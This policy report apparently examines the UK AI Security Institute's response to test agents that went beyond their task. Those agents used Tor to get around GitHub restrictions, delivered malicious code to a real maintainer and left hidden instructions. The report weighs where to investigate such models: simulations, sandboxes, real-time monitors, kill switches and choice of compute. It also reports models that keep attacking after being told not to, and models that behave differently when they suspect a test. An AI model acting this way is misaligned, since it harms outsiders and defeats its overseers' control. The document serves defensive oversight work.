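The maintainer refused the code. Another person suspected it was malicious and opened it in an isolated environment built for that purpose. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented the attempts from succeeding.

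On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security team noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The agent was using Tor to get around restrictions on GitHub. AISI had no system for monitoring the test itself, so an agent that used only ordinary connections might have gone unnoticed for longer. Staff stopped every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. That afternoon they cut off access to the models throughout the institute, and over the following days reviewed more than 212,000 messages, according to the security company NeuralTrust.

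An hour is a quick response, but the first unsanctioned action was on 25 July, a Saturday, and the alert came on a Tuesday.

AISI has said only that the runs took place in its research environment, on virtual machines separate from its other systems. Earlier in July, AISI published a case study about searching its research platform for mistakes in the cloud settings, so the platform is probably in a commercial cloud. No public information connects the incident with the AIRR.

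### AISI's explanation and its critics

AISI concluded that the agents were trying to complete their task and kept looking for ways to do it. The task was hard, and in some runs AISI accidentally made it harder with a faulty prompt that led the agent to think it could succeed only by going beyond the intended limits. Other agents went beyond those limits even though they had the instructions they needed. AISI had not told the agents what they must not do on the internet, because it had not thought such instructions necessary for models trained to behave well.

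AISI also urged caution about the results. It had seen a small number of events under unusual conditions and could not say how likely they were elsewhere. It was unsure when the agent understood that its targets were real.

Willison was most surprised that AISI had not restricted the agents' network access. Since the filters were off too, he found the attacks "entirely unsurprising". AISI had already answered part of this criticism, explaining that both choices were common practice and that no agent had escaped from its sandbox, the isolated environment where its commands ran. That is true, but the sandbox did not protect outsiders such as the maintainer, because it had an open connection to the internet.

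AISI accepted that it had not reconsidered open access quickly enough as models improved, though it had recent reasons to. On 21 July it reported finding cheating in all its tests of cyber capability, and OpenAI announced the same day that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. The first unsanctioned action by a model under test at AISI came four days later.

AISI's incident seems unlikely to have been a publicity stunt, because the institute has no model to sell and GitHub confirmed that some of the agents' actions had broken its terms of service. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that some commentators wondered whether the recent incidents were a stunt to show off developers' new models.

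AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests and promised three changes before resuming them:

- tighter controls on internet access, which staff would have to justify for each test;
- monitoring that can flag or block an action while the test is running;
- test designs that assume a model may exceed its task, with checks that the task is possible.

By 1 October, AISI had made these changes with NCSC's help and could resume most of its testing, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). AISI called this the first phase of the work. In August, NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, had said that detecting an incident afterwards would not be enough and called for real-time oversight, according to UKTN's *NCSC concerned over ‘unsanctioned actions’ of frontier AI models*. The second change addresses this point.

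Outsiders have yet to confirm AISI's account. In August the institute said it intended to have METR conduct an independent review, and it has since begun sharing the transcripts. But as of 17 November, AISI's list of publications did not include a METR review, and METR does not appear to have published one.

### Reproducing the behaviour without the internet

If investigators cut a model off from the internet, it might never show the behaviour they want to study. AISI's follow-up research suggests this is a smaller problem than it sounds, at least for some models.

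In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) restarted the worst run from just before the agent submitted its malicious code. They gave Mythos 5 a summary of its work so far, as AISI's software does during any long run, and let it continue. Whenever the model issued a command, a simulator with no internet access made up a realistic result instead of running it.

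The researchers then added evidence to the summary that the maintainer was a real person who had nothing to do with the test. After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said, if asked, that an attack was harmful and out of scope. But when they let it carry on with the task, it attacked in every sample, even after 16 additions. When they also added a section with instructions not to attack, it attacked in three of 25 samples.

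Clear instructions evidently help a lot, and they might have worked better in the original prompt than in a summary. But they are too unreliable to contain a model. With only 25 samples, the true attack rate could plausibly be from 3 to 31 per cent.

The team also tested eight models in 100 invented scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 per cent of samples, GPT-6 Astra in 32 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7 per cent. Investigators could therefore have found the behaviour in Mythos 5 without putting anyone at risk.

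Simulation works less well if the model realises that it is in one. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89 per cent of samples that the results of its commands were fabricated, compared with 24 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and less than 10 per cent for the others. A model may attack more readily if it thinks its targets are fake, or behave better than usual if it suspects that its conduct is being tested. The second effect might explain why Anthropic's newer models attacked much less often than Mythos 5, but Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much of that improvement was real.

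For more realism, investigators could build a replica of the victim's network that actually carries out the agent's commands but has no outside connection. They could fill it with saved copies of the websites and software packages the agent used in the incident. They would have to avoid any live link to the originals, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face reached the internet through the store that supplied their packages.

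A closed replica would also protect against simple mistakes. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for developers, gave one of its test targets an invented name that turned out to match a real internet domain. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* reports that models considered attacking it in a small fraction of cases. The wrong name would have done no harm in a replica with no outside connection.

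If investigators still needed the real internet, they could allow only approved addresses. But this would not have prevented AISI's incident if the approved list had included GitHub, which agents often need for downloading tools. The filter would have to let agents download files without letting them create accounts, post messages or submit code. Even then, some agents might send information out by hiding it in what looked like an ordinary request.

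Testing a model in simulation and then in a closed replica should be enough for most investigations. Testing on the real internet might add some evidence about a model that recognises simulations, such as GPT-6 Astra, but it would be hard to justify exposing strangers to a model already suspected of causing harm.

### Keeping the model and its commands apart

A model running on Isambard-AI can attack something only if another program carries out the commands it writes. AISI already separates the model from that program in its tests. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* describes how each command runs in a sandbox that limits what the model can reach.

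The safest arrangement would be to run the model on Isambard-AI in Bristol and the sandbox on AISI's own servers. Isambard-AI is poorly suited to hosting the sandbox anyway, because BriCS recommends packaging software in containers, which normally share the node's operating system. A virtual machine has its own operating system, which makes it harder for an agent to break out.

Some of the analysis would need no sandbox, because investigators could record the model's internal activity or train it further without giving it any tools. However, some formats for storing models can hide code that runs when a program opens the file. AISI should accept only formats that contain nothing but data, and should read any program that comes with the weights before running it.

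With this arrangement, the nodes in Bristol would need only one connection, to AISI's servers. Simulations would complicate this, because Järviniemi and colleagues ran theirs with Anthropic's Opus 5, a closed model. AISI could call Opus 5 from its own servers or run an open-weight model instead on a few more nodes in Bristol.

BriCS does not appear to publish its rules on what the login and compute nodes may connect to. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that users who download from Hugging Face without logging in share a limit tied to one internet address. At least some nodes can therefore reach outside websites, and many users appear to share the same address. If an agent attacked someone from that address, the victim could not tell which project was responsible. A website that blocked the address might also cut off uninvolved researchers.

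Blocking outgoing connections from compute nodes would not be unusual. Compute nodes at Australia's National Computational Infrastructure have no outgoing internet access, according to *NCI*, a discussion on a software company's forum. At Edinburgh's School of Informatics, most compute nodes cannot reach some popular services, and the University of Edinburgh's *Cluster networking* explains how users can save models on shared storage and run them offline. Sigma2's *Networking on nodes* sets out separate rules for login and compute nodes on Norway's national service, where login nodes can connect to the entire internet. BriCS could publish similar rules, with a stricter set ready for AISI's nodes.

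Agents under test should never use login nodes, whatever rules apply to those nodes. An agent there could submit jobs and copy files as an ordinary user.

Shared storage could also let an agent affect other people. Every project on Isambard-AI has a public folder, and BriCS warns that users from all other projects can see its contents. If an agent under test could write to one of these folders, it might leave hidden instructions for other users' coding agents, much as AISI's agents did on GitHub. AISI's nodes should have no access to the public folders.

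It might be simpler to use Phase 1 of Isambard-AI, which has its own storage and the same type of node as Phase 2. Its 42 nodes are enough to run five copies of Mistral Large 4 on eight nodes each, which could complete the 30,000 behavioural tests described earlier in about three and a half days. Phase 1 could not retrain all the model's weights, because that takes at least 175 superchips and it has 168. The government would have to move Phase 1's other users elsewhere, but the much larger number on Phase 2 could keep working.

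### Watching a test as it runs

Bristol's security logs should record logins and unusual network traffic, but they would probably not reveal that an agent was planning to deceive someone. AISI would have to monitor the agent directly and could not rely on the agent's own explanation. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for believing its targets were simulated. Anthropic had a similar incident with the same model and concluded that its monitoring system would probably have missed it because the model's reasoning made the actions sound acceptable.

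A monitor should therefore assess each action before the agent takes it. Anthropic now uses one that looks for attempts to escape a test or unexpected internet access. It blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person, according to CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents*. Monitoring would be easier on nodes that needed to contact only AISI's servers, because any other attempt to connect would be a reason to stop.

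The monitor would need little extra computing. At the speed assumed earlier, eight copies of Mistral Large 4 would together generate 16,000 tokens a second. In BriCS's test, GPT-OSS-120B handled more than twice that on a single node. One extra node might therefore keep up with all 64, provided the monitor read each token only once. A stronger model, or one that reread the earlier part of a conversation before judging each action, would need more.

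AISI would have to meet some of these conditions anyway before testing a closed model. Anthropic now requires outside testers to use sandboxes without internet access, monitor tests continuously and check whether the tasks are possible. Testers must also first have the model look for flaws in the sandbox, under close human supervision, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*. OpenAI said it would assess testers' requests for internet access and review the conditions for stopping a test, CyberScoop reported. No developer would check AISI's precautions when it tests an open-weight model, so the institute should apply the same rules to itself.

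### Stopping one test without stopping the machine

AISI could stop a test at several points. The table applies if AISI runs the sandbox on its own servers and uses isolated nodes in Bristol.

| What to cut off | Who could do it | Other users who would lose service |
|---|---|---|
| The sandbox that carries out the agent's commands | AISI | None |
| The link between AISI and the isolated nodes | AISI or BriCS | None |
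| AISI's jobs on Isambard-AI | AISI or BriCS | None |
| Isambard-AI's connection to the outside | University of Bristol | Probably all of them |

AISI should cut off the sandbox first, because that immediately stops the agent from acting. Cancelling the jobs first would be less reliable, since jobs on Isambard-AI sometimes get stuck as they finish. The 24-hour job limit is a weak backstop. It would have interrupted AISI's worst run after a day, but investigators' software would normally start the next job and let the agent continue.

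The university's "kill switch" would be the last resort. In 2024 Williams and Alam said the team's main security aim was to limit how much else an incident affects, which they called its "blast radius". They did not specify whether the switch could disconnect a single project. All of Isambard's outside traffic then passed through the university's network, so cutting that link would have disconnected everyone. The university might reasonably hesitate to do that because of one suspicious message.

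A victim of an attack may also not know whom to call. Only members of active projects can submit a request to BriCS's helpdesk, so an outsider, such as the maintainer of open-source software, could not use it to report an attack. They would have to find someone at the university, or at Jisc, which runs the academic network. BriCS does not seem to publish an emergency number for outsiders or name the people who can order a disconnection.

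AISI could avoid depending on Bristol by controlling the first two cut-offs itself. It could require someone to be on duty whenever an agent with tools is running, including at weekends, and have the sandbox shut down automatically if the monitor fails. July's alert came on a weekday morning and the team began its review within minutes, so it is little evidence of how AISI would cope overnight.

Shutting down a test does not remove what an agent has already left outside it. AISI had to work with GitHub to delete what its agents had created there and to notify the people the agents had contacted. Until the material was gone, any other agent could find the same accounts and instructions. To know what to remove, investigators would need a complete record of the agent's commands, stored where the agent could not alter it.

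## Other places to run the analysis

If AISI has to run the sandbox on its own servers anyway, it may not need to put the model on Isambard-AI. It could examine a closed model on the developer's computers, or rent GPUs from the cloud company it already uses. For many incidents, one of these would work at least as well as Isambard-AI. But the AIRR is cheaper than the cloud, and neither an AI developer nor a cloud company could easily switch it off.

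The table compares the sites for an investigation that needs 256 GPUs for two weeks.

| Site | Time to start | Capacity | Security | Who could interfere | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI | Minutes to a day after a valid order | Ample | Fine for open-weight models, doubtful for dangerous closed ones | Few people outside the UK | About £100,000 of computing the state has already paid for |
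| Developer's own computers | Nine days to reach an agreement after the Hugging Face attack | Ample | No new copy of the weights | The developer and its government | Little or nothing |
| AISI's commercial cloud | Minutes for a few GPUs, uncertain for 256 | Ample, if other customers are not using it | AISI controls its users, but the cloud company controls the hardware | The cloud company and the US government | Perhaps £400,000 to £800,000 |
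| AIRR Cloud | Apparently not yet open to AISI | Not published | Depends on the companies chosen | Depends on the companies chosen | Probably similar to other clouds |
| Government systems cleared for secret work | Not published | Not published | Probably the best | Possibly a foreign supplier | Not published |

### The developer's computers

A developer already has the weights of its closed model, software that runs them and plenty of suitable GPUs. If the analysis ran on the developer's systems, nobody would have to convert the model for Isambard-AI, which could take weeks, and there would be no second copy of the weights to steal. These big advantages explain why most outside testing of closed models is done on the developer's systems.

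The developer would also control the evidence. After the Hugging Face attack, METR had to find out for itself that OpenAI's first set of transcripts was far from complete. AISI could reduce this risk by asking the developer for a hash of the weights on the first day. If AISI later obtained a copy, or watched the developer load one, it could confirm that nobody had substituted a different version.

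AISI could also send its own staff and software to record the model's internal activity on the developer's machines and bring back only the recordings. But the developer would still see every test, and the US government could still stop foreigners from using an American company's model, as it did in June.

Developers will provide large-scale access to their models when they like the purpose. techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic will give Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab up to £200 million in credits and model access. But the companies keep control of the models, so a similar deal for AISI would not make it any more independent of them.

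### The cloud that AISI already uses

AISI built its research platform on Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest commercial cloud, according to AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*. AISI's researchers already have accounts there, and its engineers know the platform. For a small investigation of an open-weight model, AWS could easily be the fastest place to start.

AISI also seems to be preparing to handle valuable model weights in the cloud. Its advertisement for a cloud security job, *Principal Platform/ Product Security Engineer*, lists secure handling of "high-capability model weights" among the duties. These weights could be from open-weight models, or from models that AISI has trained to be more dangerous, so the advertisement does not show that any developer has sent AISI a closed model.

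Over two weeks, AISI used several AI models to look for security flaws in a separate copy of its platform. The attacking agent started with an ordinary researcher's access. One model found a five-step attack that reached other users' work and data without those users doing anything, and finding it took less than £150 of computing. The flaw also applied to the real platform, and AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it.

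AISI has fixed the flaw. In the exercise, one basic commercial alarm system detected none of the agents' activity and a more advanced one detected some of it, so a commercial cloud is not automatically safer than a university supercomputer. But the other users of AISI's platform are its own staff, and AISI can rearrange the platform without asking Bristol.

A developer might also find AWS easier to accept. Amazon already offers Anthropic's Claude models to its cloud customers, so it probably runs them on its own computers. If Anthropic agreed, Amazon could set up a private copy for AISI without sending the weights to a new organisation. AISI would still have to negotiate what it could record or alter, because the usual service only provides API access.

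The drawback of using Amazon's cloud is that Amazon has invested heavily in Anthropic, so it would have a financial interest in an investigation of a Claude model, even if the company behaved perfectly. Microsoft has a similar relationship with OpenAI, and Google develops Gemini. AISI would therefore be wise to keep a working account with a second cloud company, preferably one with no stake in a leading developer.

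An American cloud company's data centre in London would still be subject to American influence. The US CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American authorities order such companies to hand over data they control, even when the data are abroad. AISI can encrypt stored weights with its own keys, but the GPUs have to decrypt the weights to run the model. The US government could also restrict the services American companies provide to foreign customers. A copy of the weights on a British university's machine would be safer from US government action.

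Isambard-AI also depends partly on American companies. They designed its chips and built the machine, and its administrators log in with accounts on AWS. AISI should find out whether those administrators could still log in if Amazon withdrew its service.

### What two weeks would cost

The two-week investigation would take 86,016 GPU-hours, worth about £90,000 to £108,000 at Isambard-AI's rough lifetime cost.

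Cloud prices are harder to pin down because they change often and large customers negotiate discounts. There seems to be no reliable current price for this amount of computing in a British data centre. The best available comparison is from November 2024, when ExCALIBUR (2024), a British supercomputing research programme, published slides about Isambard-AI that put the price of an AWS server with eight H100 GPUs at about $100 an hour, or $12.50 per GPU.

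Amazon announced large price cuts for these GPUs in 2025, so the table also shows the cost at half the 2024 price. The table uses an exchange rate of $1.35 to the pound.

| | Cost per GPU-hour | Cost of 86,016 GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| AWS at the 2024 price | £9.26 | £796,000 |
| AWS at half that price | £4.63 | £398,000 |
| AIRR, averaged over Isambard-AI's life | £1.05 to £1.26 | £90,000 to £108,000 |

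On these figures, the cloud would cost roughly four to nine times as much. AISI could still afford it, because even £796,000 is about 1.2 per cent of its annual budget before the recent increase. The basic set of analyses on Mistral Large 4 would cost roughly £75,000 to £150,000 for about 16,300 GPU-hours.

Each H100 on this type of server has 80 GB of memory, less than each GPU in Isambard-AI. With a 16-bit copy of Mistral Large 4 spread over 32 GPUs, the cloud servers could hold only 20 conversations of 100,000 tokens at once, compared with 66 on Isambard-AI. AISI could rent newer GPUs with more memory, probably at a higher price.

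Cloud providers might charge extra for moving data out, which would matter if investigators wanted to take away 200 terabytes of recorded activity. They could avoid most of these charges by analysing the recordings in the cloud.

Renting makes much less sense for constant use. At the 2024 price, renting the cloud equivalent of all of Isambard-AI would cost nearly $600 million a year, more than the estimated minimum cost of owning and running the real machine for five or six years. Keeping just 256 cloud GPUs idle all year would cost about $28 million. The cloud is a sensible reserve only if AISI can wait until an emergency to start paying, and enough GPUs may not be free at that point. The ExCALIBUR slides include the same doubt ("if you could even get them?") about renting on this scale.

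AISI could reduce that risk by paying a cloud company for a guaranteed option on 32 GPUs, enough to start most of the analyses. It could try to rent the rest once it knew it needed them.

The AIRR's low price is also slightly misleading. The government has already bought Isambard-AI, so taking 86,016 GPU-hours from it would add little to public spending, but other users would lose those hours. If the government replaced them with cloud computing, it would have to pay the cloud price, so the saving would disappear and the best reason to use Isambard-AI would be control.

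### AIRR Cloud

The government is planning to add commercial cloud computing to the AIRR, which might eventually give AISI access to both. DSIT's *AIRR Expansion AI Cloud Compute* (2025), a notice to possible suppliers, describes a contract worth up to £250 million. The service would provide a baseline amount of computing, plus extra GPUs on demand, which an emergency investigation would need.

In February 2026 DSIT added that it wanted one main supplier to manage contracts with a range of cloud companies. AISI might then be able to choose a company unconnected with the implicated model's developer. But AISI would also have to trust the main supplier, and would need to know whether that supplier's staff could see the weights.

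DSIT originally expected the AIRR Cloud contract to start on 23 June 2026. At the end of April, Contracts Finder's *AIRR Programme Lead and Design* (2026) described the cloud procurement as upcoming, and in late July DSIT still referred to AIRR Cloud as a future addition. The government does not appear to have announced a supplier since.

A small pilot has gone ahead, but AISI could not have used it because the *Cloud access call* (2026) was for small and medium-sized companies. They had one week in July to apply. The plan was to give about 20 projects up to £400,000 of cloud credits each, with a ballot if too many applied. The call makes no provision for emergencies.

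The pilot suggests that, during an incident, the government could instead keep the implicated model on Isambard-AI and give cloud credits to displaced researchers. Replacing 86,016 GPU-hours at the 2024 AWS price would cost about as much as two awards from the pilot. The researchers would have to adapt their programs, and those with sensitive data might not be able to move, but moving most of them would be much easier than moving a secret model. BIST should make sure the final AIRR Cloud contract allows this.

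### Systems cleared for secret work

The government needs somewhere else to run an investigation that becomes classified, because Isambard-AI cannot take it. The armed forces clearly have computers that can handle secret material. Sovereign AI's *Offer Beyond Investment* describes defence as working at every level of classification, including on systems disconnected from other networks, but also mentions critical gaps in deploying AI on equipment in the field.

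It is much less clear whether any of these systems could run a trillion-weight model. The government does not publish how many GPUs they have, and ordinary office systems cleared for SECRET would not need any. AISI would want at least 32 large GPUs with fast links between them to run a full copy of Mistral Large 4. It would also have to get its software approved before an incident.

A secret system might also depend on foreign suppliers. The Ministry of Defence's *Army support for integration and maintenance of edge, computation and storage capabilities* (March 2026) described a contract to move Army software onto Google Distributed Cloud, a version of Google's cloud that customers can run on their own premises. The notice does not establish that this system is cleared for secret work or has enough GPUs for a large model, but it shows how hard it is to keep AI developers out of the supply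 chain. If the implicated model were Gemini, investigators might have to examine it on software from Google, its developer.

A secret system would still probably be the best place in Britain to run an unreleased model with strong hacking skills, if one is large enough. AISI has good links with the intelligence agencies and NCSC, so it may already know whether one is. If none is large enough, buying about eight modern GPU servers for a secure government site would be more direct than trying to make a university supercomputer suitable for secret work.

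### New money and machines

Britain gained several new sources of money or computing in 2026. The published terms of each say little or nothing about emergencies.

| Commitment | Main purpose | Do the published terms provide for emergency use? |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's $250 million of computing over five years | Research on the safety and security of AI agents | No, but the terms are not final |
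| A further £120 million for AISI | AISI's work in general | Not specifically, though AISI could presumably buy computing for it |
| £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit | Investigating and responding to incidents involving AI agents | Emergencies are its purpose, but it has no announced computers |
| £250 million for AIRR Cloud | Research by universities, companies and public bodies | No |
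| £750 million AIRR supercomputer | Research, including running models and agents on a large scale | No, but the government will control access |

In October, Nvidia announced that it will donate $50 million of computing a year through cloud companies based in the UK, using computers in the UK. Most of it will go to the wider community of AI safety and security researchers, with a share for Imperial College London and for two new laboratories led by Oxford and University College London. At the 2024 AWS price, $50 million would buy four million GPU-hours, so a two-week investigation would use about 2 per cent of a year's donation.

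Nvidia's announcement dedicates the computing to research and does not mention AISI or incidents. It is a better guide to the purpose than CNA's description, "safety testing of agents", which sounds closer to an investigation. Nvidia has yet to agree on the providers and commercial terms, so the government could still ask it to let AISI borrow a small amount of the computing in an emergency. Because Nvidia sells chips to many of the leading AI developers, AISI should also make sure the company could not refuse a particular investigation.

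The extra money for AISI is more flexible. If AISI spent £6 million of the £120 million on cloud computing, it could run seven investigations of 86,016 GPU-hours each, even at the 2024 price. But there does not seem to be a public breakdown of the spending, and the money might be better spent on more staff, since METR ran short of readers before it ran short of computing.

The Budget on 28 October also provided £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate and respond to incidents involving rogue agents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026). This sounds like the specialist capability Narayan promised two weeks earlier. The unit would probably need the same computers as AISI, so the government should decide soon whether the unit can use AISI's share of the AIRR. Otherwise the unit might have less computing power for responding to an incident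 than AISI has for testing models in advance.

The £750 million supercomputer will not be ready in time for any incident in the next year. The first phase should open in early 2028 with up to 10 megawatts of power. The full machine should follow in the 2029–30 financial year, at 20 to 30 megawatts. DSIT plans to spend £400 million of the budget on specialised hardware, mostly for inference. The other £350 million has to cover conventional AI hardware and the data centre.

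Specialised inference chips could be excellent for behavioural testing, the analysis that uses the most GPU-hours, and DSIT wants the machine to run large numbers of agents anyway. But new types of chip may also be the hardest to start a model on quickly, because somebody has to adapt the software first, and some may not be able to record internal activity or train a model. For an urgent investigation, AISI would probably want the conventional part of the machine, which DSIT has not yet specified in detail. Reserving emergency access to that part before choosing a host would be sensible.

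Isambard-AI is currently in a better position than any of these, because the government has already reserved the right to pause its users' work. The September update to the *AI open access call* (2026) names BIST instead of DSIT as the department that shares this power with UKRI.

### The case for a public machine

The strongest reason to keep public supercomputers available for emergencies is that a company supplying computers in their place may be involved in the incident. AI developers control their own computers, and the largest cloud companies have ties to developers. On a publicly controlled machine, investigators could repeat a developer's tests without asking its permission or telling it what they were looking for.

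Ministers and industry groups make a broader version of this argument. In HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), Narayan says Britain must not rely entirely on technology from overseas. ITPro's *Autumn Budget 2026* (2026) reports that UKAI, which represents British AI companies, warned before the Budget that the country risked becoming a "vassal state". UKAI is not neutral, because its members would benefit from more spending on British technology. But the June order against Anthropic and the dispute over AISI's access to new models suggest that the danger is real.

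British-owned cloud companies could provide some of the same protection without displacing researchers, though their chips would almost certainly still be American. Mark Boost, who runs one such company, Civo, welcomed the Budget but questioned whether the money would reach British firms. AISI could help by giving an emergency computing contract to a British company with enough GPUs and good security, if it found one.

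The University of Bristol built much of Isambard-AI's software from open-source programs, which it says makes the system easier to adapt and move. In an incident, operators could inspect and change this software without waiting for a supplier. Using open-source programs would also help AISI keep a similar setup elsewhere in case Isambard-AI were down.

AISI may have done some of that already. In 2026 it published an Engineering Playbook that describes the systems behind its tests, including the use of supercomputers to host the largest open-weight models. AISI does not name a machine in the announcement, but Isambard-AI is an obvious candidate. If AISI has used it this way, starting such a model there in an emergency should be much less risky.

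### The case against

Of the objections, developers would care most about security. McIntosh-Smith told TechInformed that Isambard-AI's protections included penetration testing and a full cyber assessment, but Bristol does not appear to have published the results. Even good results would not remove the risks of a shared machine. Moving a closed model from a commercial cloud to Bristol could easily make it less secure.

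Researchers have a different objection, which is that an investigation takes computing time most of them could not replace. The amount is small, though. The *AI open access call* alone had a budget of up to eight million GPU-hours, nearly a hundred times as much as the two-week investigation, and Sovereign AI has offered up to one million GPU-hours to a single start-up. If the operators spread the loss fairly, an occasional investigation would cause only minor disruption to science, but frequent ones would cause more serious disruption.

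Isambard-AI's H100 GPUs are also getting old. The H100 dates from 2022 and will be several generations behind by about 2030, when Isambard-AI's contract runs out. Access to the latest hardware was one of the reasons DSIT gave for buying cloud computing. The H100's age should not stop Isambard-AI from running a large open-weight model in the next year or two, since investigators can use more nodes to make up for the smaller memory. It would be a bigger problem if developers began to build models around features that the H100 lacks, or stopped testing their software on it.

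Nvidia's David Hogan described Isambard-AI to TechInformed as a place where companies can prove their models before expanding elsewhere. AISI could use it similarly for open-weight models, starting an investigation on its own share and renting newer GPUs if the work outgrew that share. With a closed model, AISI would usually do better to start on the developer's computers and ask for a separate copy only if it had reason to doubt the results.
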